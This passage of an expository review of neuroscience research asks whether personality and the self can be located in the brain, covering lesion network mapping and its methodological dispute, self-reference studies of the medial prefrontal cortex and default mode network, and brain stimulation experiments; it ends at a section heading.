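Behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia usually impairs a person's conduct before their memory. The disease destroys nerve cells in the frontal lobes and the front of the temporal lobes, typically starting around the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula, a fold of cortex at the side of the brain. *The prefrontal cortex* cites it as an example of a condition that damages the orbital and ventromedial areas. The effects of such damage include apathy, overeating, blunted or unstable emotions, tactlessness and loss of empathy.

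In *Neuroanatomy of the self*, Bruce Miller and colleagues (2001) looked for more radical changes among 72 patients with frontotemporal dementia. Seven had changed dramatically, for example in how they dressed or in their political or religious beliefs. In six of the seven, the damage was greatest in the frontal lobe on the non-dominant side of the brain, which is the right side in most people. Only one of the 65 patients without this pattern of damage had such a change.

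The difference is striking, but it is based on seven people. It also isn't clear that their traits had changed. In DeYoung's theory, religious and political commitments are learned adaptations rather than traits. Someone could drop a lifelong religion because they had become more open or more impulsive, or because they no longer cared what their family thought.

Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, studied what makes relatives feel that a patient is no longer the same person. They questioned 248 people with a family member who had frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or ALS, which mainly destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. Relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia reported the greatest loss of identity, and relatives of those with ALS the least. Changes in moral traits, such as honesty and compassion, best predicted these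 judgments, while memory loss mattered little by comparison.

These judgments reflect what people care about in each other, which may not match how much a personality has changed. If a generous man becomes mean, his family will probably say he is a different person, but they may not say this if he becomes less curious. Damage that changes how someone treats others will therefore seem to destroy personality more than damage that changes other traits just as much. This could be one reason the frontal lobes are so prominent in the literature.

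Alzheimer's disease usually begins in regions that support memory, but it also changes personality. *The relationship between personality traits and Alzheimer's disease* (Bednorz and Religa, 2026) describes a study of 22,611 people in which neuroticism rose and other traits declined faster during cognitive impairment.

### Can different lesions disrupt the same network?

Lesions in different parts of the brain can be followed by the same change in behaviour. *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior* (Darby, Horn and colleagues, 2018) collected 17 published cases of people who began to commit crimes after a brain lesion. Some lesions were in the medial prefrontal cortex, others in the orbitofrontal cortex or various parts of the temporal lobes, and no single region was damaged in all 17 cases. The researchers suggested that the lesions had disrupted a single network at different points.

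Darby and colleagues tested this with lesion network mapping. Researchers rarely have scans of the patients' brain connectivity from before the injury, so they use scans of about 1,000 healthy people. They mark each lesion's location on a standard brain and calculate that location's functional connectivity with every other region in the healthy people. They then combine the results for all the patients and look for regions connected to most of the lesions. Darby and colleagues found that all 17 lesions were connected to the same network, which includes regions involved in moral decisions and in understanding other people's minds. The finding held in 23 further cases where it was less certain that the lesion had come before the crimes.

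We can't tell from these cases how likely such a lesion is to make someone a criminal. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that doctors tend to publish a case only if they find a link, so the many patients with similar lesions who never broke the law are missing from the published cases. Michael Fox, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette that the method's predictive value was still unknown. Another team analysed the same 17 lesions by looking at which regions tend to be active together during tasks. *The origins of evil* reports that the resulting maps overlapped by at most 29.4 per cent, which suggests that the cases differ considerably.

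In *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, Gillian Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 61 patients who had become aggressive after a lesion. Again, no region was damaged in even half of the cases. They sorted the lesions by connectivity and found two groups. Fourteen lesions were connected to the anterior cingulate cortex and areas involved in motivation, and the other 47 to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and areas involved in self-control. Both patterns differed from those of 716 lesions that had caused other symptoms.

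There are several reasons to be cautious about these two networks. Sorting almost any collection of lesions by connectivity will produce groups whose members share connections, so each group is likely to look distinctive. The case reports showed no clear behavioural difference between the groups. Crime was more common in the larger group (53 per cent of patients compared with 36 per cent), but with so few patients this could easily be chance. Of the 61 patients, 29 had also been in the study of criminal behaviour, so the similarity between the larger group's network and the earlier crime network is not independent confirmation.

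### The dispute over lesion network mapping

A more basic objection came in January 2026. van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, showed that the standard method amounts to a very simple calculation. Apart from optional thresholds, the value of the map at region *r* is

L(r) = (1/S) Σₛ C(mₛ, r),

where S is the number of patients and C(mₛ, r) is the average connectivity, in healthy people, between the place where patient *s* has a lesion and region *r*. The method looks up one row of a table for each patient and averages the rows. The table is the same whatever the condition.

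Suppose region A has a connectivity of 0.6 with every other region, while all other pairs have a connectivity of 0.1. If patients with one condition have lesions in B, C and D, and patients with an unrelated condition have lesions in E, F and G, the map for each condition will point to A. With 20 to 25 lesions scattered around a real brain, the map already correlates above 0.62 with a map of how strongly each region is connected to the rest of the brain.

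Van den Heuvel and colleagues re-analysed 102 published networks and found that some regions, such as the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, appeared in up to 74 per cent of them. They had lesion data for 78 of the networks, and 70 of these didn't differ significantly from the networks that random lesions would produce. The recurring regions look much like the network of the smaller aggression group, which also includes the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex.

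Defenders of the method reply that good studies don't rely on the average alone. In *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026), Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox argue that comparing lesions with those that cause other symptoms deals with the problem. Both studies of antisocial behaviour made such a comparison. Van den Heuvel doubts that any extra test can help when every map comes from the same table. František Váša, a neuroscientist at King's College London, takes a middle position because he thinks the critique didn't prove that the maps contain no condition-specific information.

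The best evidence for that middle position comes from Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*. They moved each lesion to random places in the brain 10,000 times, keeping its size and shape, and kept only the regions where the real lesions gave a stronger result than the random ones. For visual problems, the surviving regions were mostly in the visual system, as expected. The maps for amnesia and stuttering also partly survived. Nothing survived for migraine, though with only 11 locations the test may have been too weak. The test also correctly found nothing for a hundred lesions from a mixture of conditions.

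So the method can find something real if researchers use a strict enough test. Cui and colleagues didn't apply their test to criminal behaviour or aggression, and until someone does, we won't know whether the networks linked to those behaviours are specific to them.

### Why loss doesn't reveal location

Even a perfect map of the lesions that change a trait wouldn't necessarily show where the trait is located, because the rest of the brain produces the behaviour seen after an injury. For example, if damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex makes someone aggressive, that region may have been inhibiting an impulse that arises elsewhere.

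Damage can also remove an ability that many traits depend on. Suppose the ventromedial prefrontal cortex helps people judge how much an outcome matters to them. Someone who lost that ability might spend their savings, insult their friends and drop every plan they made. They would score as less conscientious and less agreeable on a questionnaire, though they had lost a single ability rather than either trait. The wide range of changes after ventromedial damage fits this idea, but researchers still don't agree on what the region does. Whatever its function, the region does badly on the test of control because damaging it changes so much at once.

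A lesion may also cause harm by cutting fibres that connect other regions through the damaged area. *Forensic neuropathology*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 17 patients with injuries linked to criminal behaviour. The study found damage to several bundles of fibres, including one on the right side that connects the frontal and temporal lobes. In such cases, the tissue that no longer works properly may be some distance from the lesion visible on the scan.

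Stronger evidence comes from pairs of lesions with opposite effects. If damage to one region made people less agreeable but no less conscientious, and damage to another did the reverse, the two traits would have to depend on partly different tissue. The 2022 study of frontal lesions is a step in this direction, but it separated unstable emotions from disinhibition rather than one Big Five trait from another.

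### Large effects of damage and tiny correlations

Damage to a brain region can transform someone's personality even though the region's size barely predicts personality in healthy people. One reason is that lesions are far larger than the ordinary differences between brains. Suppose the volume of a region has a standard deviation of 10 per cent of its average, and a larger volume raises some trait slightly, with a correlation of 0.05. People whose region is one standard deviation smaller than average will then be lower in the trait by 0.05 standard deviations, on average. Destroying the region removes ten standard deviations of volume. If the relation is linear, the trait falls by half a standard deviation, which takes an average person from the 50th percentile to the 31st.

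Researchers could detect a fall of that size by comparing about 63 patients with 63 healthy people, but they would need more than 3,000 healthy people to detect the correlation.

The relation between a brain region's size and personality probably isn't linear. Losing both kidneys is fatal without treatment, but most people can live normally with one, so differences in kidney size matter little among healthy people. Differences in the size of a brain region could also matter little if nearly everyone has more than enough of it. In that case, DeYoung's 2010 study could have been right about what some regions do but wrong in its prediction that their size would vary with personality.

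The invented alarm circuit is the extreme case, because destroying it would end everyone's anxiety even though its strength doesn't correlate with how anxious people are.

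## Does the brain have a network for the self?

In the 1970s, psychologists found that people remember a word better after deciding whether it describes them. Neuroscientists later had people do the same task in brain scanners, and it reliably engaged regions along the inner surfaces of the two hemispheres. Some researchers concluded that these regions serve the self.

The task measures what people believe about themselves, which is different from the basis of their traits. If we found where the man who shouts at waiters stores the belief that he is patient, we still wouldn't know why he shouts. The method also differs from that of a brain-wide association study, which would need thousands of participants. Researchers compare the same people doing different tasks, as in the question of what makes Ann anxious now, so a few dozen participants can be enough.

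### Remembering words about oneself

In 1977 Rogers and colleagues showed people a list of adjectives and asked one question about each. Some questions were about the word's appearance (is it in capital letters?), its sound (does it rhyme with another word?) or its meaning (does it mean the same as another word?). Psychologists already knew that people remember a word better after thinking about its meaning than after thinking about its sound or appearance. For other words, Rogers and colleagues asked whether the word described the person, and people remembered those words even better, a result called the self-reference effect.

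Symons and Johnson (1997), in *The Self-Reference Effect in Memory*, pooled 129 comparisons from later experiments. Judging whether words described oneself improved memory for them by 0.65 standard deviations compared with thinking about their meaning, but by only 0.35 compared with judging whether they described someone else. The advantage was smaller when the other person was someone the participants knew intimately, such as their mother, but not when the person was merely familiar, such as the television host Johnny Carson.

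Symons and Johnson attribute the effect to two ordinary features of memory. Deciding whether "stubborn" describes you may remind you of an argument with your sister, which gives you another way to recall the word later. You also sort the words into those that fit you and those that don't, and grouped words are easier to remember. If this explanation is right, other tasks that encourage both processes should work almost as well, and they did. People recalled about as many words after judging whether each described something desirable as after judging whether it described themselves.

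In this account, people remember words about themselves well because they know a lot about themselves and have practice using that knowledge. More recently, Kim and Philipps (2026), in *The self-specificity of the incidental self-reference effect*, found that people remembered words paired with themselves best, words paired with someone close to them less well, and words paired with a stranger worst. Participants rated the close person as equally familiar but less relevant to themselves. Relevance to oneself may therefore help memory independently of knowledge, though it comes in degrees and doesn't require a special memory system.

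### From a memory test to the middle of the brain

In *Finding the Self?*, Kelley, Macrae and colleagues (2002) turned the memory task into a brain-imaging experiment. People in the scanner judged whether an adjective described them, whether it described President George Bush, or whether it was in lowercase letters. The letter task controls for seeing words and pressing buttons, and the Bush task controls for thinking about a person's character.

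According to a review by Molnar-Szakacs and Uddin (2013), *Self-Processing and the Default Mode Network*, judging oneself or another person engaged the left inferior frontal gyrus, a region involved in language, and the anterior cingulate cortex. The medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, responded selectively when people judged themselves. *Medial Prefrontal Activity Predicts Memory for Self*, by Macrae, Moran and colleagues, compared words that people later remembered with words they forgot. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex while people judged a word predicted whether they would remember it, which connected the brain response to the self-reference effect.

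Judging one's own character usually engages a second area further back in the brain, made up of the posterior cingulate cortex and the neighbouring precuneus. Georg Northoff and colleagues grouped these regions with the medial prefrontal cortex as the *cortical midline structures*. In 2006 they proposed that these structures carry out self-referential processing, which means relating information, such as a word, a picture or a memory, to oneself.

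The brain's response to one's own face is a problem for this proposal. Molnar-Szakacs and Uddin describe an experiment in which people looked at pictures that blended their own face with that of someone they knew. Regions on the outer side of the right frontal and parietal lobes became more active as the pictures contained more of the person's own face. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and precuneus fell when people saw their own face, but not when they saw the other person's. So these midline regions don't become more active for everything to do with oneself. They respond most consistently when people think about their own personality, which is only part of what we usually mean by the self.

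### A gradient from self to other

Comparing judgments about oneself with judgments about a president doesn't establish whether the brain treats the self differently or just treats strangers differently. *A meta-analysis of functional neuroimaging studies of self- and other judgments* (Denny, Kober and colleagues, 2012) pooled 107 studies of people judging themselves or others. Both kinds of judgment engaged the medial prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate cortex and the left temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the ear.

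Within the medial prefrontal cortex, judgments about oneself tended to engage lower parts and judgments about others higher parts, with no boundary between them. The higher in the region a study's reported peak of activity was, the more likely the study was to have tested judgments about others. The researchers took this gradual change as evidence that the region's functions are spread out instead of having separate locations.

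The gradient is an average over many studies. *The Self-Concept Is Represented in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex* (Levorsen, Aoki and colleagues, 2023) reports that the vertical position of the peak for self-judgment has varied by as much as 8 centimetres across individual studies. More recent work suggests that the gradient is curved, not a straight progression from self to other.

The split between the lower and upper parts may depend on what matters to the current choice, rather than on self and other. *What makes the dorsomedial frontal cortex active*, a 2013 review, describes this rival proposal by Timothy Behrens and co-workers, in which the lower part deals with whatever matters to the choice and the upper part with values that a person only models. If I order lunch for a friend, her tastes matter to the choice and mine don't, so her tastes should engage the lower part. Most experiments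 can't separate the two ideas, because people usually choose for themselves.

Direct recordings also suggest that judging oneself and judging someone else have a lot in common. *Electrocorticographic evidence of a common neurocognitive sequence for mentalizing* (2022) used electrodes placed on the brain, which track activity much faster than an MRI scanner can. Both kinds of judgment engaged overlapping areas in a similar order, roughly from back to front.

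### What the brain does between tasks

Neuroscientists had already noticed the midline structures for a different reason. They used to scan people at rest mainly as a baseline for tasks. In the late 1990s, Shulman and colleagues pooled such comparisons and found that some regions were consistently more active when people had nothing particular to do. These regions included the medial prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate cortex, and parts of the parietal and temporal lobes. In 2001, Marcus Raichle and colleagues described this pattern as a default mode of brain function. Other researchers then found high functional connectivity between these regions, which form what is now called the default mode network.

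Raichle's team suggested that the network tracks information from both outside and inside the body. *The Journey of the Default Mode Network* (Azarias, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) lists ten rival theories, though several overlap. The two most prominent are that the network monitors the surroundings for anything important and that it produces spontaneous thought.

People left alone in a scanner often think about themselves, which is a natural reason to connect the resting network with the self. *A Neural Signature of the Bias Toward Self-Focus* (2025) supports this connection by showing that the pattern of activity in the network during the first few seconds of a break predicted whether people would next choose to focus on themselves. This is better evidence than the overlap between two maps, but the network could still have a broader function that self-focused thought depends on.

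The network's high resting activity also affects how to interpret a brain map. A region that becomes less active during most tasks can seem to respond to the self only because its activity falls less when the task concerns the self. Molnar-Szakacs and Uddin suggest that a similar effect occurred with the faces, but favoured the other person. Seeing someone they knew may have led participants to think about that person, offsetting the usual fall in activity.

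### A self network or a system for inward thought?

Thinking about oneself is only one of many activities that engage the default mode network. Others include remembering events from one's life, imagining the future, working out what other people think, reporting one's feelings and making moral judgments. Finding one's way around can also engage it. All of these require people to use information that isn't in front of them. Someone deciding whether they are generous draws on memory and general knowledge, just as they would when judging whether their brother is generous or whether it is wrong to break a promise. The network may therefore support thinking that relies on internal information, whether or not it concerns the self.

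Seth Gillihan and Martha Farah made an early version of this objection in a 2005 review, *Is Self Special?*. A brain region may be more active when people judge themselves because the task involves mental processes that aren't specific to the self. Dorothée Legrand and Perrine Ruby extended the argument in 2009. By then, different researchers had proposed the right frontal cortex, the right parietal cortex and the medial prefrontal cortex as important sites for the self. Legrand and Ruby argued that the regions active during self-judgment are also active when people think about others, and that two general processes, recalling information from memory and drawing inferences from it, could explain this overlap.

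Studies of belief give this objection some support. Earlier research had found that part of the medial prefrontal cortex was more active when people accepted statements about facts, politics or religion than when they rejected them. *Self-referential belief shares common neural correlates with general belief* (Bruns, Scholz and colleagues, 2025) reports that beliefs about oneself share brain regions with general beliefs of the kind studied earlier. In the experiment, 27 people judged whether statements were true of themselves, of a close friend or relative, or of the former German chancellor Angela Merkel. If people agree with more statements about themselves than about a stranger, a region that responds to agreement could look like one that responds to the self. The participants accepted 65 per cent of the statements about themselves and 53 per cent of those about Merkel.

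But that can't be the full explanation, because the lower medial prefrontal cortex was still more active for the self than for the other two people combined when the researchers modelled accepted and rejected statements separately. Participants were also more certain about themselves (77 per cent on average) than about Merkel (62 per cent), so the difference might partly reflect certainty. They were about as certain about the close friend or relative (79 per cent), so comparing the self with that person is fairer.

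Defenders of a special role for the self can also reply that shared activity doesn't prove a shared process, because two tasks could use different neurons within the same small cube of tissue. Woo and colleagues found in 2014, for example, that physical pain and social rejection have separate patterns of activity even though they engage some of the same regions. To settle the dispute, researchers need to look at the patterns of activity within the medial prefrontal cortex as well as its overall level.

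### One network or several?

The default mode network also divides into smaller networks when researchers examine its connections more closely. One common scheme has two, called A and B. Network A is more closely linked to episodic memory (memory for particular events), and network B to thinking about other people.

In *Neural representation of time across complementary reference frames* (Xu, Sartorato and colleagues, 2026), 32 people learned the order of 15 events in an invented religious ritual. In one task, they imagined taking part in one event and decided whether another event was in the past or the future. In the other, they viewed the ritual from outside and decided whether two events happened in the same part of the day. Imagining themselves inside the ritual engaged more of the default mode network than viewing it from outside, mostly in the part called network A.

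In this study, imagining oneself at another point in time mainly engaged the part of the network associated with memory, though one might expect it to engage a self network. The imagined events weren't from the participants' own lives. Judging people's characters should depend more on the social part. If so, different aspects of the self draw on different subnetworks, and each subnetwork is also involved in tasks that have little to do with the self. An older scheme divides the network into three parts, with a central core connected to the other two, and it doesn't reserve any of them for the self either.

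### How patterns can overlap and still differ

Suppose a region contains just four cubes of tissue, and we measure the average activity in each during two tasks.

| Task | Cube 1 | Cube 2 | Cube 3 | Cube 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging oneself | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Judging a friend | 7 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4.5 |

An ordinary brain map would show no difference, because the averages are the same. The patterns are also very similar, with a correlation of 0.93. But we can still tell them apart, because cube 1 minus cube 2 plus cube 3 minus cube 4 is 4 for judging oneself and 0 for judging a friend. The weights (1, −1, 1, −1) are the first row minus the second, and Anthropic obtained its persona vectors by the same kind of subtraction.

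With real scans, a computer learns the weights from some of the data and researchers test them on the rest, much as in the attempts to predict personality from connectivity. Several teams have separated thoughts about oneself from thoughts about others this way, including Parelman, Dore and colleagues (2022) in *Overlapping Functional Representations of Self and Other Related Thought are Separable*.

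The largest test is Açıl, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues (2026), *Brain neuromarkers predict self- and other-related mentalizing*. They trained classifiers on brain scans of 21 adults who rated how well adjectives described themselves or someone they had met during the experiment, or counted the adjectives' syllables. They then tested the classifiers on 211 people from other laboratories, including adolescents and people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Given two scans of the same person, one from each kind of judgment, the classifier identified the judgment about the self 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A separate classifier distinguished judging anyone's character, whether one's own or another person's, from syllable counting 98 per cent of the time.

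Weights learned from 21 people worked for most of the others, which is good evidence that self-judgment passes part of the test of sameness. It is still much easier to detect that someone is thinking about a person than to detect which person it is. The classifier may also rely on things that merely tend to accompany self-judgment, such as stronger feelings. The classifier gave positive weight to the lower medial prefrontal cortex, but also to the anterior insula and the thalamus, which have many other functions.

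The classifier's weights fit poorly with the idea that the midline structures as a whole favour the self, because activity in the precuneus and the posterior cingulate cortex counted towards the other person. When the researchers trained classifiers on single regions, they could separate self from other using the medial prefrontal cortex or the posterior midline area, but also using the temporoparietal junction or part of the temporal lobe. Several regions therefore carry information that distinguishes self from other, including some that respond mainly to other people.

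In a further test, 49 people saw ratings of how likeable strangers had supposedly found them or their romantic partner, without being asked to judge anyone's character. The classifier for self-judgment responded most to ratings of the participants themselves. It also responded more to ratings of the partner than to no rating, perhaps because people care how others see their partner.

### What goes into judging oneself?

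Levorsen, Aoki and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Cognitive Processes in the mPFC during Self-Thinking*, tested the objection about general processes more directly. They registered their main hypotheses and methods in advance and scanned 35 Japanese students. The students judged whether adjectives such as "honest" and "greedy" described themselves and, separately, a close friend. They also said how pictures made them feel, and recalled events from their own lives that they had written down about a week earlier. Each task had a control, which for the two character judgments was deciding whether the adjective was positive or negative.

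All four tasks engaged the medial prefrontal cortex. The only significant difference between the self and the friend was in the posterior cingulate cortex, which was more active for the friend.

The patterns were more informative. In one small part of the medial prefrontal cortex, the pattern for self-judgment resembled those for the other three tasks, but a classifier could still distinguish it from each. No other sizeable region met all of these conditions. Within a larger area that earlier studies had linked to self-judgment, the classifier distinguished self from friend 63 per cent of the time. Students took slightly longer to judge themselves, but speed doesn't seem to explain the result, because the classifier couldn't reliably distinguish slow blocks of trials from fast ones (52 per cent).

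The researchers then asked how much of the self-judgment pattern they could reconstruct from the other three. They used multiple regression, which finds the weighted sum of the three patterns that comes closest to the self pattern. Because scans are noisy, even a second scan of self-judgment wouldn't reproduce the first exactly. They therefore ran the regression again with another scan of self-judgment added, to estimate the most they could expect to explain.

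Introspection, memory and judging a friend together accounted for 79 per cent of the explainable variation. This is more overlap than one would expect if the region were mainly devoted to the self. But the figure may be somewhat high, because the researchers measured self-judgment and friend-judgment against the same control task, which makes the two patterns look more alike.

To see what each task contributed, they divided the explained variation into seven shares. One share is unique to each task, one belongs to each pair of tasks, and one is common to all three. The share unique to memory, for example, is the difference between two values of R²:

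R²(friend, introspection, memory) − R²(friend, introspection).

All seven shares were significantly above zero. Levorsen and colleagues concluded that judging oneself involves at least eight mental processes: one for each of the seven shares, plus at least one specific to the self. They compared the medial prefrontal cortex to a soup pot, in which ingredients from all over the kitchen come together.

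The count of eight doesn't follow, because noise alone can produce seven positive shares. Suppose a single process gave exactly the same pattern in all four tasks, and half the variation in every scan were noise. The three other tasks would then explain 37.5 per cent of the variation in the self pattern. Each task would have a unique share of about 4 per cent, only because an extra noisy scan of the same pattern helps average out the noise. Each pair would share another 4 per cent, and 12.5 per cent would be common to all three. Adding a second scan of self-judgment would raise the total to 40 per cent, so about 6 per cent of the explainable variation would look specific to the self even though all four tasks used the same process.

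But noise can't explain why the classifiers succeeded, because they needed real differences between the patterns. So there is good evidence that self-judgment differs from each of the other three tasks. It is much less clear that the remaining 21 per cent is specific to the self. Some of it could be the same kind of noise, and some could come from processes that the other tasks didn't require, such as worrying about looking conceited. Researchers would have to rule out these alternatives to show that it was specific to the self.

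### Does the region store what people believe about themselves?

Levorsen and colleagues (2023) studied what information about the self the medial prefrontal cortex contains. They distinguished how well something describes a person from how important it is to that person's identity. Being right-handed describes most people, but few would mention it if asked who they are.

In the first of two experiments, 28 students completed sentences beginning with "I". They later rated 80 words and phrases, many from their own answers, for how well each described them and how important it was to their identity. They also rated how pleasant and familiar each item was, and how vividly it brought back memories. For each student, the researchers chose 40 items, such as "compassionate", "basketball club" and "hay fever", so that the ratings overlapped as little as possible. In the scanner, the students decided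 whether each item described them.

Forty items make 780 pairs. For each pair, the researchers calculated how similar the two patterns of brain activity were within a small sphere of tissue, and repeated this for spheres throughout the brain. They then used a single regression with all the ratings to test whether items with similar ratings had similar patterns. This method, called representational similarity analysis, can detect how a region organizes information even if it is equally active for every item.

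Items of similar importance had similar patterns in the medial prefrontal cortex. How well an item described the person made no detectable difference. A preregistered second experiment with 35 students gave the same result. It also included judgments about a friend, and the patterns didn't reflect how important an item was to the friend's identity. These results are a better answer to Gillihan and Farah than a difference in overall activity, because the analysis accounted for memory, familiarity and pleasantness, at least as far as people can rate them.

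The results of the two experiments are less consistent about where this happens. The area covered 306 cubes in the first experiment and 280 in the second, but only 25 cubes were in both. In each experiment, the strongest effect was in the upper part of the region, which Denny and colleagues had linked more to judging others. Levorsen and colleagues suggest that the layout may vary from person to person, which would count against the self on the test of sameness.

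They also tried to distinguish the patterns for items that mattered to the students from those for items that mattered to their friends. The classifier worked for items of medium importance (63 per cent) and low importance (56 per cent), but it was no better than guessing for the most important ones (50 per cent). A region that holds the self-concept should presumably separate self from friend most clearly on the most important items. Scans were noisier for important items, which may partly explain this result.

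Levorsen and colleagues call the medial prefrontal cortex "a neural locus of the self-concept", which goes further than their results support. If being compassionate and playing the piano matter equally to a woman, their model predicts similar patterns of brain activity for both, whether or not she considers herself compassionate. The patterns therefore reflect how much something matters to her, not what she believes about herself. The researchers detected these patterns only when students judged themselves, not when the same words appeared in a grammar task or a judgment about a friend. The region may use information about the self when a task requires it, and that information could be stored elsewhere.

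The best evidence that the region is necessary for self-knowledge comes from J.S., a 74-year-old man with extensive damage to the medial prefrontal cortex and neighbouring areas, whose case Levorsen and colleagues describe. When he rated his own traits on two occasions, his answers were less consistent than those of healthy people, and agreed less with the ratings of a nurse who had known him for five years. When he rated the nurse, his answers were consistent and matched the nurse's own. People with Alzheimer's disease, by contrast, often keep a stable idea of their own traits while losing many other memories.

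If the medial prefrontal cortex contributed only general recall and inference, J.S. should have had as much trouble judging the nurse as judging himself. This is a serious problem for Legrand and Ruby's account. But he is one man, and his injury covered several regions. His behaviour may also have become less predictable after the damage, making his traits harder for anyone to rate. Even if he had lost only self-knowledge, his beliefs about himself might be stored elsewhere, and the region might be needed only to retrieve them.

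The medial prefrontal cortex is reliably involved when people judge themselves, but it is also involved in many other tasks, and nobody has shown that it stores a person's traits or even their beliefs about those traits. To show that it stores such beliefs, researchers would have to read from its activity whether someone thinks she is honest, for example, and then change her answer by changing that activity. Brain stimulation and psychedelic drugs do change activity in this region, but far less precisely than this test would require.

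## What happens to the sense of self when brain activity is disturbed?

A brain scan can show that a region is active when people think about themselves, but not whether they need that region to do so. To find out whether a region contributes to the self, researchers have to change its activity and see whether the self changes too. They have tried this with magnets, electric currents and drugs, and they have studied people with brain injuries.

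These interventions can affect people's knowledge of their own traits, their sense of being a subject separate from the rest of the world, or their bodily self, which is the feeling that their body belongs to them and that they are located in it. One of these could be disturbed while another stays intact. For example, a person could lose track of where their left hand is and still know that they are stubborn.

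### Magnetic pulses over the midline

In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), researchers hold a coil against the head and send a brief magnetic pulse through the skull. The pulse makes a current flow in the neurons underneath, which can briefly disrupt their activity. Because researchers control when the pulse arrives, they can test both whether and when a region matters.

In *Parietal Cortex and Representation of the Mental Self*, Lou, Luber and colleagues (2004) used TMS on the medial parietal cortex, the area towards the back of the midline that includes the precuneus. A review by Bao, Howidi and colleagues (2021), *Self-Referential Processing Effects of Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, describes the task. The 25 participants rated how well personality words fitted themselves, their best friend and the Queen of Denmark. They then repeated their answers as fast as they could, while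 receiving a pulse within half a second of each word. A pulse over the medial parietal cortex 160 milliseconds after the word appeared made people less efficient at retrieving judgments about themselves, relative to judgments about others. Pulses over the front of the head had no such effect.

This is some evidence that the medial parietal cortex helps people retrieve what they think of themselves. But the participants only became a little worse at repeating an answer, and only when the pulse came at one particular moment. They didn't forget who they were or change their minds about their traits. The pulse may also have worked through another region. Brain scans showed that it reduced blood flow in the left inferior parietal lobule, nearer the side of the head, especially when the words concerned the self.

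Bao and colleagues found 27 stimulation studies of the self, of which ten concerned verbal judgments and memory and 17 the bodily self. Six of the verbal studies used magnetic pulses:

| Year | People | Where pulses had an effect | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 25 | Medial parietal cortex | Smaller advantage for judgments about oneself |
| 2007 | 12 | Medial prefrontal cortex | Less flattering self-ratings, compared with ratings of a friend |
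| 2008 | 10 | Medial prefrontal cortex | The same, but only for words about status and self-importance |
| 2010 | 15 | Both inferior parietal lobules, mainly the left | Smaller advantage for judgments about oneself |
| 2012 | 18 | Medial prefrontal cortex | Less flattering self-ratings, compared with ratings of a friend |
| 2019 | 14 | Medial prefrontal cortex | Fewer negative self-judgments |

Bao and colleagues suggest that the left inferior parietal lobule helps determine whether a word is relevant to oneself, while the medial prefrontal cortex processes how good or bad the word makes one look. This is plausible, but the frontal results are less consistent than the review implies. It lists the 2019 study among four that reduced people's tendency to flatter themselves, but participants in that study made fewer negative judgments about themselves, which is a more flattering result. The 2008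 participants, all women, showed no overall tendency to flatter themselves in the first place.

Stimulation may dampen emotional reactions to the words, which would reconcile these results and is a possibility the review also mentions. People would then care less about looking good and be less hard on themselves. If so, the pulses changed how people felt about the words and may not have affected what they knew about their own traits. With 10 to 18 people per study, chance could also reasonably explain some of the pattern. The reviewers had some concerns about bias in all 27 studies, mostly because the researchers hadn't registered their plans in advance.

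### Weak currents through the scalp

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a weak, steady current between electrodes on the head. The current makes neurons slightly more or less likely to fire, depending on its direction, but doesn't make them fire as a magnetic pulse does.

In *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation of the Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, Mainz, Britz and colleagues (2020) tested whether this stimulation could change how favourably people see themselves. They put one electrode on the forehead and one at the back of the head of 75 young men. A third of the men received 20 minutes of current in the direction that usually excites the cortex under the forehead electrode, a third received 20 minutes in the reverse direction, and a third received a sham treatment that stopped after less than a minute. The men then decided whether each of 80 adjectives described them.

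In every group, the men accepted about 25 of the 40 positive words and six to eight of the 40 negative ones. The differences between groups weren't significant. With 25 men in each group, the study had only about a 40 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, so it rules out only large effects. Men who had received either current tended to remember more of the words than those who had received the sham, which is odd if the two directions of current have opposite effects on the brain.

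A newer experiment did find a change, but in memory rather than self-judgment. In *Common and distinct contributions of the dorsomedial prefrontal and posterior parietal cortices*, Bates and Martin (2026) had 100 people rate how well adjectives described themselves, a close friend or Boris Johnson. During the ratings, participants received real or sham current over either the upper medial prefrontal cortex or the posterior parietal cortex. They then took a surprise memory test in which they had to tell the words they had seen from an equal number of new ones.

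The researchers scored memory with

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations. Someone who recognizes 84 per cent of the old words and wrongly accepts 16 per cent of the new ones scores about 2. With sham current over the frontal site, people scored 0.9 higher for words about themselves than for words about Johnson. With real current, the gap was 0.5. Over the parietal site, it was 1.0 with sham current and 0.7 with real current.

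The reduction in the gap was significant at the frontal site but not at the parietal one. That doesn't show that the frontal site matters more, because the difference between the sites was not significant (p = 0.54). About half of the frontal reduction came from better memory for words about Johnson, which is hard to describe as a disturbance of the self. At the frontal site, but not at the parietal one, participants could also guess better than chance whether the current was real or sham, so their expectations could have influenced the significant result.

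Results from these methods, whether positive or negative, are weak evidence about the midline structures. Magnetic pulses and weak currents act most strongly on the brain's outer surface, while the midline structures face each other across the deep groove between the hemispheres. Mainz and colleagues used electrodes measuring 5 by 7 centimetres, so neighbouring areas probably received current too. Neurons deep in a fold can also respond in the opposite way to those at the surface. Bates and Martin used a small electrode inside a ring to focus the current, but they positioned it by measuring the scalp. The location of peak activity during self-judgment varies widely across imaging studies, so a fixed position will probably miss it in some people. Steering a language model is far more precise because researchers choose exactly what to add to the model's activity.

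### Whose face, and whose hand?

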